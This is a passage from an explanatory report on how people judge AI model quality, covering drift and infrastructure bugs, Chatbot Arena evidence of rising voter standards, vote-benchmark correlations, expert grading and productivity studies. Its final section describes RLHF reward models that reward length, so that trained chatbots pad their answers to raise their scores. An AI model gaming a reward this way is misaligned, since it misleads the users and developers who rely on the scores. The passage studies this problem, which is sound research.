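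The code results show how a model can seem better to one person and worse to another. The June version put formatting marks around its code, so the code failed when a program ran the whole answer. Someone who copied only the code would have found it correct more often than before. On the Wikipedia questions, the March version sometimes gave the right answer in the wrong format, so the software using it reported an error.

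The study proves that the GPT-4 service changed, but its results are too mixed to show a general decline. Some enthusiasts took it as proof that GPT-4 had become less useful, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

These two versions were dated snapshots, which OpenAI kept available unchanged through its API, the service other companies' software uses. An OpenAI employee said of the API that "the models are static there", but Willison suspected that ChatGPT changed much more often. Some API names, however, point to whichever version is current. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one such name, two months apart. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

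Answers can also get worse because of faults in the systems that run an unchanged model. In August 2025, Claude users began reporting worse answers, and some suspected Anthropic of saving money at busy times. Anthropic denied this but found three bugs, which InfoQ describes in *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). One sent requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of those to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Another corrupted the output and, according to The Decoder, could produce odd characters or broken code. The third interfered with how Claude Haiku 3.5 chose its next word for almost two weeks.

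In an account Willison quoted, Anthropic said its own tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. In its incident report *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users whose detailed complaints had helped it find the bugs.

Much the same happened the next spring with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model:

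- On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make replies faster.
- On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after a long pause, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive.
- On April 16, it told the model to keep its messages short. A later test found that this lowered performance by 3%.

Developers who used the same models through the API were unaffected. At first, Anthropic had trouble telling the complaints apart from normal variation in feedback.

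OpenAI investigated its own programming assistant, Codex, and reported finding no single large fault (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*). Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. But people had also started connecting Codex to more tools, and more of their sessions ran so long that the model had to replace the conversation with a summary, which made its work less accurate. A user could therefore get worse results from the same model because she was using it under harder conditions.

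### Votes on models that stayed the same

These cases show that complaints can be right even when a company's tests find nothing wrong. But the products were changing, so we can't tell from these cases whether people also become harder to please. To test that, researchers need people to judge the same models repeatedly over a long period without knowing which models they are.

Chatbot Arena collected such judgments incidentally. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes the site's public voting records for frozen (unchanging) models. It includes 33 dated snapshots and 73 models with fixed open weights, the published numbers that determine how a model behaves. It excludes 23 names that could refer to a changing model. The resulting dataset has 1,260,967 blind votes on 2,231 pairs, cast between May 2023 and August 2024.

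For the same pair of models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (95% interval about 1.4 to 2.1), compared with an average share of 17.1%. The calculation compares each pair only with itself, so the arrival of better or worse models can't have caused the rise.

Few pairs, however, stayed on the site for the whole period. Most of the votes (92%) came in 2024, and a typical vote was on a pair that stayed on the site for only about two months. The overall trend therefore combines many short, overlapping records. As a simpler check, fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes both in May to October 2023 and in February to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%. The later votes came an average of 5.3 months after the earlier ones, so the share rose by about 1.5 points a month, close to the main estimate.

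Voters rejected more pairs, but those who picked a winner still favoured the same model. The table covers January to August 2024, when the site had the most votes.

| Outcome | Average | Change per month |
|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | 17.2% | +1.91 points |
| Tie | 19.3% | +0.05 points (could be chance) |
| One answer wins | 63.5% | −1.96 points |
| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | 66.5% | 0.00 points |

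If voters had become careless or less able to tell the answers apart, the stronger model's share should have moved towards 50%. That share could plausibly have changed by at most 1.9 points in either direction over those months, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points.

The ranking was less stable in 2023. The stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months, when there were few votes and only a few early models. The share never fully recovered. The claim that relative judgments held steady therefore applies from about December 2023.

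### A standard that rises

"Both are bad" is an absolute verdict, because it says that neither answer was good enough. Choosing a winner is a relative verdict. Chen, Zheng and Zhu describe the difference with a simple threshold model. Let q_A and q_B be the quality of the two answers as the voter sees it, and r the lowest quality she accepts. She votes "both are bad" when

max(q_A, q_B) < r

Suppose a voter rejects both answers if neither meets her standard, and otherwise votes for the better one. If answer A is worth 7 out of 10 and answer B is worth 5, a voter with a standard of 6 votes for A. If her standard rises to 8, she rejects both, although she still thinks A is better.

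The rise in the fourteen pairs can be expressed as a change in r. Suppose the quality of the better answer follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The share of rejections is the part of the curve below r:

rejection rate = Φ((r − μ)/σ)

Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given point. A rate of 15.5% puts the standard 1.02 standard deviations below the average, and a rate of 23.3% puts it 0.73 below, so the standard has risen by about 0.29 standard deviations. The shift is modest, but in about one comparison in 13, the better answer would have met the old standard and does not meet the new one.

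The same formula gives 23.3% if the standard stays the same and the answers get worse by 0.29 standard deviations. Voters might also have started to read more carefully, which lowers the quality they see in the same answer. Chen, Zheng and Zhu count both closer reading and a higher standard as becoming "pickier", and they say the two can't be told apart from the votes. The share for the stronger model stayed flat, which is a small hint that the standard rose, because closer reading should also have helped voters choose the stronger model, as it seems to have done for the Berkeley students who checked facts.

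The paper bases its prediction that this share will stay flat on older psychological research on comparison. Someone with two answers in front of her can choose the better one without remembering any outside standard, so a shift in that standard should hardly affect her choice. The threshold model doesn't by itself predict a flat share. If the stronger model wins 60 of 90 decisive votes and nine of the 90 turn into rejections, its share stays at two thirds only if six of those nine were its wins.

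### Other reasons for more rejections

Harder questions, a change in how the site ran the models or a redesigned page could also have increased rejections. Chen, Zheng and Zhu repeated the calculation in 28 ways and found a rise every time, of between 0.97 and 2.61 points a month. The table shows some of these results and separate tests of the voters.

| Votes used, or factor held equal | Monthly rise in "both are bad" |
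|---|---|
| All pairs of frozen models | 1.71 points |
| Language, subject and difficulty of prompts held equal | 1.63 |
| Easy English prompts, single question | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic snapshots only | 1.41 |
| Models with fixed open weights only | 2.12 |
| Models whose answers kept a steady length | 1.16 |
| Only changes between updates to the voting page | 1.03 |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 |
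| Same voter judging the same pair | 2.30 |
| First recorded votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

Changes in the prompts are the hardest explanation to rule out, because the records don't contain the prompts' text, only features such as the language and seven difficulty tags that an AI model assigned. A visitor in 2024 might have asked a harder question than a visitor in 2023 with the same tags. Comparing repeated prompts would be a better test, but the estimate for prompts that recurred often, 1.61 points a month, is so imprecise that the true value could be slightly below zero. Those records also don't show whether the same prompts recurred throughout the period.

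The recorded prompt features explained only about 2% of the variation in votes within a pair, so unrecorded ones could also matter. By the paper's calculation, the rise would still be 0.98 points a month if all prompt features together could explain 10% of the variation and the unrecorded ones distorted the trend as strongly as the recorded ones. Under the same assumption about distortion, the rise would disappear only if all the features together could explain 23%, which is reassuring, although nobody knows the true percentage.

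A frozen model can also behave differently if someone changes its hidden instructions or its limit on answer length. Only eight of the 40 models checked passed a strict test for steady answer length. Answers from Llama 3 70B, whose weights were fixed, got about 6% longer each month, so its settings or the questions people asked it had probably changed. The smaller rise among models with steady answer lengths suggests that such changes may account for part of the trend, though those pairs also come from a different mix of models and months.

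Changes to the voting page seem to matter little. The site's programmers changed the page's code 56 times, and eleven of those changes were major. Rejections rose or fell by an average of 1.6 points at the major changes, no more than on dates without a major change.

On 7 August 2024, a week before the records end, daily traffic rose from about 5,800 votes to 7,500, and rejections of the same pairs jumped by 8.7 points. Experience with better AI is unlikely to have raised people's standards that much overnight. The cause could be an influx of different voters or something else about the site. Leaving that week out lowers the monthly rise from 1.71 to 1.56 points, so the jump doesn't account for the trend.

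### Old voters and newcomers

Ratings of an unchanged product can fall because enthusiasts arrive first and sceptics later. To test this, Chen, Zheng and Zhu followed 24,508 voters who were active for at least a month. These voters became harsher at about the same rate as the site as a whole. Harshness also rose when the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, though only 11,642 votes allowed that comparison. The site identifies voters by network address, so some of those counted as one voter may be several people sharing a connection.

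Newcomers also became harsher over time. By August 2024, a newcomer's first recorded vote on a given pair was 11.6 points more likely to be "both are bad" than in May 2023. Practice on the site can't explain this. Later arrivals may already have used better chatbots elsewhere, or they may have been more demanding from the start.

Seeing a strong pair of models in one round did not make voters harsher in the next. The team could check this because the site chose which models each voter saw. The result fits the adaptation-level theory that the psychologist Harry Helson set out in 1964, in which people judge each new thing against a standard they form gradually from all their similar experiences. Flattering descriptions can raise expectations of one named model, but here the expectations would come from the whole field and apply to models whose names the voter can't see.

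The study has no record of which other AI systems the voters had used, so it can't test that explanation directly. The average quality of the models on Arena rose almost in a straight line, so anything else that grew steadily over the same months would fit the votes equally well. Chen, Zheng and Zhu propose an experiment in which some people work with strong AI and others with weak AI, then everyone rates the same saved answers. Arena's voters also chose to spend their time comparing chatbots, so the general public's standards may rise more slowly.

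### Improvement that satisfaction hides

Across all of Arena, voters rejected both answers about as often in August 2024 (20.6% of the time) as in May 2023 (19.4%), even though the models had improved greatly. The average rating of the models in each month's votes rose from 823 to 1,067 over that period. A model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, counting ties as half a win.

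The last figure probably slightly understates the progress, because August had the most rejections and its records cover only two weeks, one of which had the unexplained jump. In other months the share fell as low as 13.8%, but even that is a small drop for such a large improvement in the models.

A rough calculation shows how much improvement the rising standard may have hidden. For the same pair of models, "both are bad" was 17.8 points more common in August 2024 than in May 2023. Subtracting that increase from 20.6% suggests that, by the standards of May 2023, voters might have rejected both answers only about 3% of the time. The margin of error runs from zero to about 8%, and the calculation assumes that the whole change within pairs came from the voters.

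Satisfaction ratings would have shown almost no progress over those 15 months, while side-by-side comparisons would have shown people preferring the new answers to the old ones most of the time. When people's standards rise, an unchanged product gets lower satisfaction ratings, and one that improves only as fast as those standards appears not to improve. Rising standards may also have contributed to the GPT-5 backlash, though many of those complaints were about a lost personality or a forced switch.

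Satisfaction is still worth measuring. If people now use chatbots for harder work, an answer that was good enough in 2023 may really be inadequate today. Chen, Zheng and Zhu recommend reporting one measure based on a fixed standard and another based on the current standard.

### Correcting for the drift

A company that wants to know whether its product has declined can ask people to judge some frozen models over the same period. If the standard rises for everyone, the frozen models' ratings will fall too, and the company can subtract that fall:

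adjusted change = change for the product − change for the frozen models

Suppose the rejection rate for an assistant's answers rises from 15% to 23%, while the rate for the frozen models rises from 15% to 21%. Six of the eight percentage points are common to both, and the remaining two may reflect a real fault in the assistant.

The method worked well on Arena's votes. Of the eighteen frozen models with enough votes to test, seventeen showed a clear rise in rejections. A company that tracked only its own ratings would have concluded that those seventeen had gotten worse. To correct each model's results, Chen, Zheng and Zhu measured the monthly drift using only pairs that didn't include that model, then subtracted it. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Three models still showed a clear rise, and one showed a clear fall.

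This success shows that the drift was common to most models, but it doesn't prove that the judges caused it. Harder prompts would also affect all the models, and the subtraction would remove that effect too. To keep the prompts from changing, a company could show people the same saved prompts and answers every month. It could also ask which answer in each pair is better and, separately, whether each is acceptable, instead of offering "both are bad" as an alternative to choosing a winner.

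The correction matters because a gradual rise in people's standards can increase rejections about as much as a real fault. Suppose a bug affects 16% of requests, as Anthropic's did in its worst hour, and raises rejections of those answers from 20% to 60%. Overall rejections then rise by 0.16 × 40, or 6.4 points, about as much as rejections by Arena's voters rose in four months with no change in the models. The bug would suddenly raise rejections of the product but not of the frozen models, whereas rising standards would raise rejections of both.

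The published Arena records used in this study end on 14 August 2024, before GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 was released. Repeating the calculation on later votes could show whether standards kept rising at that pace or levelled off.

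## How well human judgments agree with independent measures

Voters who have become harder to please can still prefer the more capable model. To check whether they do, researchers compare a ranking based on votes with one based on benchmarks. They usually report Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other.

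### Votes and benchmarks

On the French site Compar:IA, voters' rankings of models agree fairly well with benchmark results. Zilinskas and colleagues matched 38 of the site's models to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and uses no votes, and found a correlation of 0.717. They repeated the comparison with individual benchmarks and with rankings adjusted for style.

| Benchmark | Models | Raw ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for length and language too |
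|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| LiveBench (mixed questions) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

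If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.717 means that voters' ratings and the index put about 76% of model pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. With 38 models, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.5 and 0.85.

Even two groups of voters don't agree perfectly, so perfect agreement between voters and an independent measure would be too much to expect. Compar:IA's ranking correlates at 0.792 with Arena's over 49 models, only a little higher than its correlation with the index.

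Adjusting the ranking for formatting lowered its correlation with all seven benchmarks. If formatting only misled voters, the adjustment should have raised the correlations. Each fall could be chance, since every interval for the change includes zero, though the one for FrontierMath only just does. The seven falls are also not independent evidence, because many of the same models appear in several rows. Adjusting for length and language as well lowered six of the correlations and raised the one with Aider Polyglot, which was based on only ten models.

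These results do not support the idea that style control makes the ranking a better measure of capability. They are consistent with the view that well-formatted answers also tend to be better, but they are too imprecise to establish it. The test also left out some of the models that style control moves most, such as GPT-5.3, which has no match in the index.

For the ten chatbots that AI agents had trained, Huang and colleagues found almost the same agreement. They measured how far each chatbot had closed the gap between the unfinished model and NVIDIA's finished one, taking the median over 12 benchmarks. This median had a correlation of 0.73 with the chatbots' ratings, or 0.72 with style control. With only ten chatbots, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. The typical length of a chatbot's answers predicted its raw rating slightly better (0.78), so the result can't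 show that voters were responding to ability.

The agreement also varied a great deal between benchmarks. It was highest for WildBench (0.95) and Arena-Hard (0.85), but both use an AI judge to rate chat answers, and the same style could sway both the judge and the voters. SciCode (0.82) and GPQA Diamond (0.77) are stronger evidence that votes track capability, because whether their answers are correct doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Two mathematics competitions showed no clear relation to the votes, with correlations of 0.10 and −0.30. With ten models, any correlation between about −0.65 and 0.65 could be chance.

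The chatbot trained by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 66.7 on one of those mathematics competitions, while NVIDIA's, answering without extended reasoning, scored 21.7. Yet voters ranked the Muse Spark-trained chatbot eighth out of ten. It had learned to reason at length before answering, which made it good at competition mathematics, but the voting site hid that reasoning. In 8.6% of its answers, the reasoning used up all the available space and the site had to ask for a final answer, which gave voters good reason to mark those answers down.

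Benchmarks can miss ability too. The chatbot trained by Step 5 Preview scored 2.3% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% that guessing would give, because it left the required last line out of 1,504 of its 1,584 answers. A person reading those answers could have seen which option it meant, but the scoring program marked them wrong.

### Why close models are hard to rank

A correlation above 0.7 can coexist with an almost random order at the top of a ranking. Suppose capability and vote ratings both follow a bell curve, and measure each in standard deviations, the typical spread between models. A rank correlation of 0.717 then corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.73, and a model's rating is:

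rating = 0.73 × capability + everything else

"Everything else" includes style, the kinds of question people ask, chance in the votes and faults in the benchmarks. Its standard deviation is √(1 − 0.73²), or about 0.68. If two models differ in capability by d, the chance that voters rate the more capable one higher is:

Φ(0.73d / (0.68 × √2)) ≈ Φ(0.76d)

| Gap in capability (standard deviations) | Chance that votes put the models in the right order |
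|---|---|
| 2 | 94% |
| 1 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 58% |
| 0.1 | 53% |

A weak old model and a strong new one usually differ in capability by one or two standard deviations, so human votes nearly always rank them correctly. The leading models in any month may differ by only a tenth of a standard deviation, and votes then identify the more capable model only slightly more often than chance. Collecting more votes would reduce only the random part of the error.

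In Huang and colleagues' results with style control, voters ranked the chatbots trained by Grok 4.7, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, GLM-5.3 and MiniMax M3.1 Flash second to fifth, in that order, with only 36 points between them. The benchmarks reverse the order of five of the six possible pairs among these four chatbots. The overall correlation between votes and benchmarks is still 0.72, mainly because both place the same chatbots near the top and the same ones near the bottom.

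Some disagreements between human rankings and independent measures are too large to explain by the models being close in capability. On Compar:IA's live ranking in July 2026, Gemini 2.5 Flash was 5th and the later, larger Gemini 3.1 Pro was 15th, although Flash scores 140 on the Epoch index and Pro scores 155. That 15-point gap is nearly three quarters of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. With style control, Flash ranked 12th and Pro 27th, so Flash was still ahead.

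Ranking many models also differs from judging whether one model has improved. When the agents in Huang and colleagues' experiment trained their chatbots for three more days, changes in votes had no relation to changes on benchmarks (correlation −0.19). But the typical benchmark change was only about 2% of the gap to NVIDIA's chatbot, so voters had very little improvement to notice.

### Experts judging finished work

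Arena voters mostly judge short answers in a minute or two, whereas *GDPval*, an OpenAI study (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), asked professionals to judge whole pieces of work. The tasks covered 44 occupations, and experts with an average of 14 years' experience based them on their own jobs. A typical task took a professional about seven hours and produced a document, spreadsheet or slide deck.

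For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the models' work with a professional's. They saw the request, any attached files and the unlabelled results, and spent over an hour on each comparison. The researchers removed model names from the filenames but did not edit the work itself. They acknowledge that graders may still have recognised some models, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

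These graders saw a large difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5, which people in the earlier blind tests could hardly tell apart. GPT-4o's win rate against the professionals was 12.5% and GPT-5's was 39.0%, which puts GPT-5 about 260 points ahead on the Elo scale. This doesn't contradict Surge AI's near-tie on personal subjects, since being better at spreadsheets doesn't make a model better at talking with someone about a breakup.

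Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the reasons graders wrote for their choices, but did not estimate how much formatting and accuracy each contributed to those choices. Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for layout and appearance, and GPT-5 for following instructions and calculating correctly. GPT-5 lost to the professionals mainly because of formatting errors, while Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they hadn't followed the instructions. Claude came first overall, with graders rating 47.6% of its work at least as good as the professional's. It led on slides, spreadsheets and PDFs, and GPT-5 led on plain text.

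So careful experts also reward presentation. The researchers then gave GPT-5 a prompt with instructions to convert its documents to images and check them for faults before submitting them. This removed the black squares that had spoiled over half of its PDFs, cut the share of slide decks with glaring formatting errors from 86% to 64%, and raised the win rate by 5 percentage points. Some of that gain may have come from better content, because the prompt also included instructions to check that the work was correct and complete. Fixing formatting can also improve more than style, since a client can't read a chart that runs off the edge of a slide.

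Two expert graders in GDPval agreed 71% of the time. If every comparison had one right verdict and graders made independent mistakes, each would be right about 82% of the time (0.824² + 0.176² = 0.71). When other experts reviewed work by GPT-5 that had lost, they rated it better than the professional's 23% of the time. A single expert's verdict on two pieces of work of similar quality is therefore weak evidence, and GDPval depends on averaging many verdicts.

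OpenAI built the test and sells some of the models in it, but a competitor's model came first, so favouritism is a poor explanation for the results. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, which is not a model developer, reports results from a later test with a similar design. This test uses freelance projects such as architecture, animation and web apps, and human evaluators decide whether an AI's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. The best AI system passed on 2.5% of projects when this test came out. Claude Fable 5 now passes on 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%.

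The newer models also had better software around them, so the rise doesn't come from the models alone. Rising expectations can keep satisfaction ratings from showing improvement, but they are less of a problem here because evaluators can compare a new model's work with the professional's, which stays the same from year to year, instead of with their memory of the last model.

### Raters with an expert's answer beside them

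In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), 47 volunteers rated answers by ten AI systems to 62 questions, from mathematics to professional knowledge. Most people who judge a chatbot don't have a correct answer to compare with, but these volunteers saw each AI answer beside a reference answer written by one expert and checked by at least two others. They rated how faithfully the AI answer matched the reference, from 1 (completely unfaithful) to 5.

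Their ratings were consistent (0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 3, while the other eight systems, including ChatGPT with GPT-5.2, averaged 1.8 or 1.9, slightly below "mostly unfaithful".

A correct answer that makes different points from the reference gets a low rating, as Aledhari and colleagues acknowledge, so these results should not be read as a ranking of competence. The low group averaged about 1.8 even in mathematics. If accurate, that would mean GPT-5.2 usually missed the substance of the expert's solution, which is hard to believe of a leading model from December 2025. Automatic measures of similarity to the reference also found almost no difference between Claude and ChatGPT. The paper concludes that people notice something the measures don't capture, but flawed ratings would produce the same mismatch.

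The blinding may have been imperfect because each volunteer had collected the answers by pasting every question into ten named websites. The researchers removed the names before the rating began, but volunteers may have remembered some answers or recognised a system's style.

With 47 raters and 62 questions, the study was easily large enough to detect a gap of this size, but it had no second group that rated the same answers without the references. It therefore supports only the conclusion that trained people who share a reference can apply it consistently. It doesn't show whether the reference makes them better judges of competence.

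### How much faster people think AI makes them

People also judge an AI by how much it seems to help them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compared that impression with how long developers took to complete tasks. The researchers work at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems.

Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A virtual coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on that task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The outcome was the change in average time:

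change = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

| | Effect of AI on time taken |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the programmers expected to need 76 minutes with it, later believed they had needed 80, and actually needed about 119. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with an interval from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% time saving the programmers believed they had achieved.

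The programmers had logged their own times throughout, but nobody does the same task both with and without AI. To estimate the benefit, they had to imagine how long the work would otherwise have taken, and their experience with the project evidently didn't make that easy.

The trial compared AI tools with no AI tools, so it doesn't show that people misjudge which of two models is better. It also covered one demanding setting and used models that are now old. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers".

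The slowdown has probably disappeared with newer tools. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) ran the same kind of experiment with 57 programmers and over 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part before took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 newcomers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but the real benefit is likely to be larger than these estimates, because people who valued AI most were avoiding the experiment. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him twenty hours but that AI could finish in two.

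Lower pay may have kept other programmers away. Some programmers also worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made their times unreliable. METR therefore treats the new figures as only weak evidence about the size of the benefit.

Meanwhile, people feel they benefit more from AI than they used to. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. People can gain more speed than value if they use AI for things that weren't worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard for data they could have read in a table.

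The survey didn't measure respondents' actual output, so we can't tell how far off their estimates were. Some appear exaggerated. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR was able to review public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who know the earlier trial well, reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have corrected, or overcorrected, for a common tendency to overestimate AI's benefit, or their work may be less suited to AI. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the answers may come disproportionately from enthusiasts.

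Programmers can also be right about their own speed and wrong about how much more software their company produces. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records from 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity, but the companies' software output did not rise to match. When programmers used AI agents, colleagues took longer to review code, made more comments and sent more of it back. A programmer who says that AI doubled her pace may be describing her own work accurately without seeing the extra time her colleagues spend reviewing it.

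A more direct way to test a new model is to give some people the new model and others the old one, then measure what they achieve. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this design. Participants had eight working hours to make an AI training program run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. This is one task in a small trial, but the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of either model. Asking participants in a larger trial how much their model helped would show whether people notice an improvement of this size.

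### When people judge competence well

The evidence that human judgments track capability is strongest when the gap between models is large. Votes agree with benchmarks across a wide range of models, and professionals as a group clearly distinguished GPT-4o from GPT-5, even though any two professionals often disagreed. When the gap is large, individual mistakes partly cancel out across many people, but a shared bias, such as a taste for longer answers, does not.

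People should also rank models more accurately on tasks they can check themselves. An answer key for a mathematics competition lets a researcher score a model, but it doesn't help a visitor who can't solve the problem and is asking about something else. People used an AI tool less when they could see the errors in its diagrams. However, there appears to be no experiment in which people rank the same models on tasks that are easy and hard for them to check, so the idea that checkable tasks improve rankings is plausible but untested.

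Expertise probably helps people judge finished work, since Wu and Aji's experts penalised serious planted errors far more than the crowd did. But it did not help programmers judge how much time AI had saved them, and the economists and machine learning experts were even further off.

The evidence that reference answers improve human judgments is indirect. A professional's finished work gives evaluators a fixed standard, and trained raters can apply a written reference consistently. But neither the freelance test nor Aledhari and colleagues' study included judges without a reference, so the benefit is untested. A single reference can also make judgments worse when a question has several good answers.

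It is also unproven that people judge models better after longer use. On Compar:IA, bold text mattered less in longer conversations, but voters had chosen to continue those conversations, so length may not explain the difference. The programmers in Becker and colleagues' trial worked with AI on many tasks and still misjudged its effect at the end, perhaps because people can't tell from practice with a tool how the work would have gone without it. Comparing two models over a longer period might work better, especially if people recorded their results. Someone could toss a coin each morning to choose between the old model and the new one, record how long each job took and how many corrections it needed, and compare the totals after a month.

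## What happens when models are trained on these judgments

A shared taste for longer answers may move a model up or down a ranking by a few places. It can do much more when a developer trains a model on people's choices, because the training pushes the model to do more of whatever people tended to choose. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first fits a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers. The reward model gives any answer a score r, and the developer adjusts it to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

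loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns a difference in scores into a probability. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with a score for each answer in place of a rating for each model. If both answers have the same score, the predicted chance of the person's actual choice is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, the chance is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If the rejected answer scores 2 points higher, the loss is 2.13. The data record which answer people chose but not why, so any feature that helps predict the choice can raise the score.

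The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot:

training goal = r(answer) − λ × (distance from the original chatbot)

A larger λ keeps the new version closer to the old one. Without the penalty, the chatbot can drift into strange text that happens to score well.

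### How a small preference grows

Suppose a reward model depends on only two features, whether an answer is correct and how long it is:

r = 1.0 × correct + 0.2 × (length in hundreds of words)

With these invented weights, people care much more about correctness than length. They choose a correct answer over an incorrect one of the same length 73% of the time, but choose an answer over an equally correct one that is 100 words shorter only 55% of the time.

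The developer uses this reward to train a chatbot that initially gets 60% of questions right and writes 200 words per answer. Getting more questions right is hard, so training raises accuracy only to 65%, which adds 0.05 to the average score. Writing longer answers is easy, and the increase from 200 to 500 words adds 0.6. Length therefore accounts for 92% of the gain.

The trained chatbot always writes long answers because they score best, even though people chose the longer answer only 55% of the time. The reward model predicts that the chatbot will win about 66% of comparisons with its old version if it still gets right everything it got right before. If its answers were the same length as before, it would win 51%.

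The prediction assumes that people like an increase from 400 to 500 words as much as one from 200 to 300. They may find a 500-word answer tiresome, but a reward model fitted to shorter answers wouldn't reflect that.

### Length in early reward training

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found the same pattern in real training. They trained small Llama models on three sets of preferences. The first came from people comparing answers to general questions, and the second from upvotes on technical answers on Stack Exchange. In the third, an AI wrote both replies in each conversation, one to be helpful and the other to be unhelpful.

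| | General questions | Technical questions | Artificial conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between an answer's length and its reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after training (tokens) | 100 to 230 | 203 to 257 | 59 to 94 |
| Share of the reward gain left when comparing answers of similar length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

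For general questions, people preferred the longer answer only slightly more than half the time, yet length accounted for almost all of the improvement in reward. Length mattered less for technical questions, perhaps because the answers were already close to the maximum length when training began.

To find out why the reward models relied so heavily on length, the researchers tracked the models' predictions for individual pairs of answers during training. For most pairs, the scores of the two answers stayed close together. Confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly favoured the longer answer. A few easy pairs in which the longer answer won may therefore have shaped the reward models more than the many pairs in which people's reasons were harder to detect.

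The team then replaced the reward model, which predicts human preferences, with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. The formula worked about as well. AI judges preferred the resulting chatbots to the original ones 56%, 59% and 64% of the time in the three settings, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for chatbots trained with the real reward models.

The AI judges may have favored longer answers too, but training for length must also have changed something else about the answers, at least for the general questions and the conversations. When the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the original chatbot, that answer won only 48%, 57% and 52% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for straying from the original chatbot prevented empty repetition, so the chatbot had to become more descriptive to produce longer answers.

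Subtracting points for length can remove the reward for padding. In the two-feature example, a penalty of 0.2 points per hundred words would be enough. But when Singhal and colleagues tried a length penalty, training did not raise the reward for either kind of question. It did for the conversations, but AI judges then preferred the ordinary chatbot's longer answers 56% of the time.

They also tried balancing the data, by removing pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often for each size of length gap. The results differed greatly:

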